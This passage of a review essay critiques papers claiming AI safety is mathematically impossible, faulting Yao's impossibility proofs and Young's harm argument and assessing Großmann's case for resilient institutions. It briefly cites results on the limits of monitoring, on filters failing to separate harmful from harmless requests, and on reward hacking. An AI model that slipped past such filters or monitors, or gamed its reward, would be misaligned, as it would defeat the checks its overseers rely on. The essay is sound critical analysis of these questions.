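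Yao then offers five "pillars of impossibility". According to one, safe agent policies have zero volume in the space of all possible policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would be a problem if developers picked policies at random. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, use exactly the same weights at every position in the picture. They also have zero volume among all networks whose weights can vary freely, but engineers build them easily by writing this property into the design.

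The argument also rests on a proof that checking whether a policy is safe is intractable in the worst case. Some policies are very easy to check, such as one that refuses every request, and the theorem doesn't show where useful policies fall between these extremes. Yao wrote that a Lean check of the main theorems was in progress, but such a check couldn't show that real AI systems fit Yao's definitions.

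Yao's second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), starts from the proven theorem that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Yao infers that any useful network must contain "catastrophes" almost everywhere. Yao then argues that an AI would itself have to be a universal approximator to interpret a network or check its safety, so it would be full of catastrophes too. On this basis, Yao uses short corollaries to call interpretability research and AI-assisted alignment research self-defeating, and automated safety verification impossible.

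The argument fails at several points. The ability to approximate any function belongs to a whole family of networks, not to a single trained network, and the family includes harmless members, such as a network that always outputs zero. The paper also cites Hassler Whitney's theorem about singularities, the points where a smooth function folds or pinches, as showing that they are dense in almost every function. But in Whitney's theorem about maps from one plane to another, the singularities of a typical map lie along curves, which take up no area.

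For the most common kind of network, Yao also counts a catastrophe wherever the slope of the output changes. A tax schedule has such a change at every threshold where the rate rises. Some changes in a network's output are dangerous, but we can't tell which from the shape of the graph.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the more modest claim that no specification can capture harm completely. The proof sketch assumes that any definition of harm outside the system must contain information that the specification lacks. This need not be true, since a copy of a phone book can contain everything in the original. Young may still be right about harm. A hospital choosing between one badly injured patient and five with moderate injuries has no agreed rule for which choice does less harm. But this example supports the theorem's assumption, and the theorem adds little beyond that assumption.

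### Großmann's case against relying on alignment

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) uses many of these results more carefully. It cites Alfonseca and colleagues on the limits of monitoring, and Yao only for the narrow claim that some safety checks are intractable. It also draws on theorems about voting and reward hacking, and on proofs that filters can't reliably separate harmful requests and answers from harmless ones in every language model.

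Großmann concedes that the verification results cover the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check. Großmann argues that the worst case is still the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee, since such a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult situations too. This is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. A problem can be solvable for the systems we choose to build even if no method solves it for all systems.

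The more persuasive part of the argument doesn't depend on impossibility theorems. If a system fails once in a million uses, it will fail about a thousand times in a billion, and some failures may spread between systems. Agents that behave well individually can also produce bad results together. Großmann therefore wants governments and companies to invest in more resilient institutions without waiting for somebody to solve alignment. That advice would be sensible even if every AI system came with a proof that it met its specification, because the specification could be wrong.
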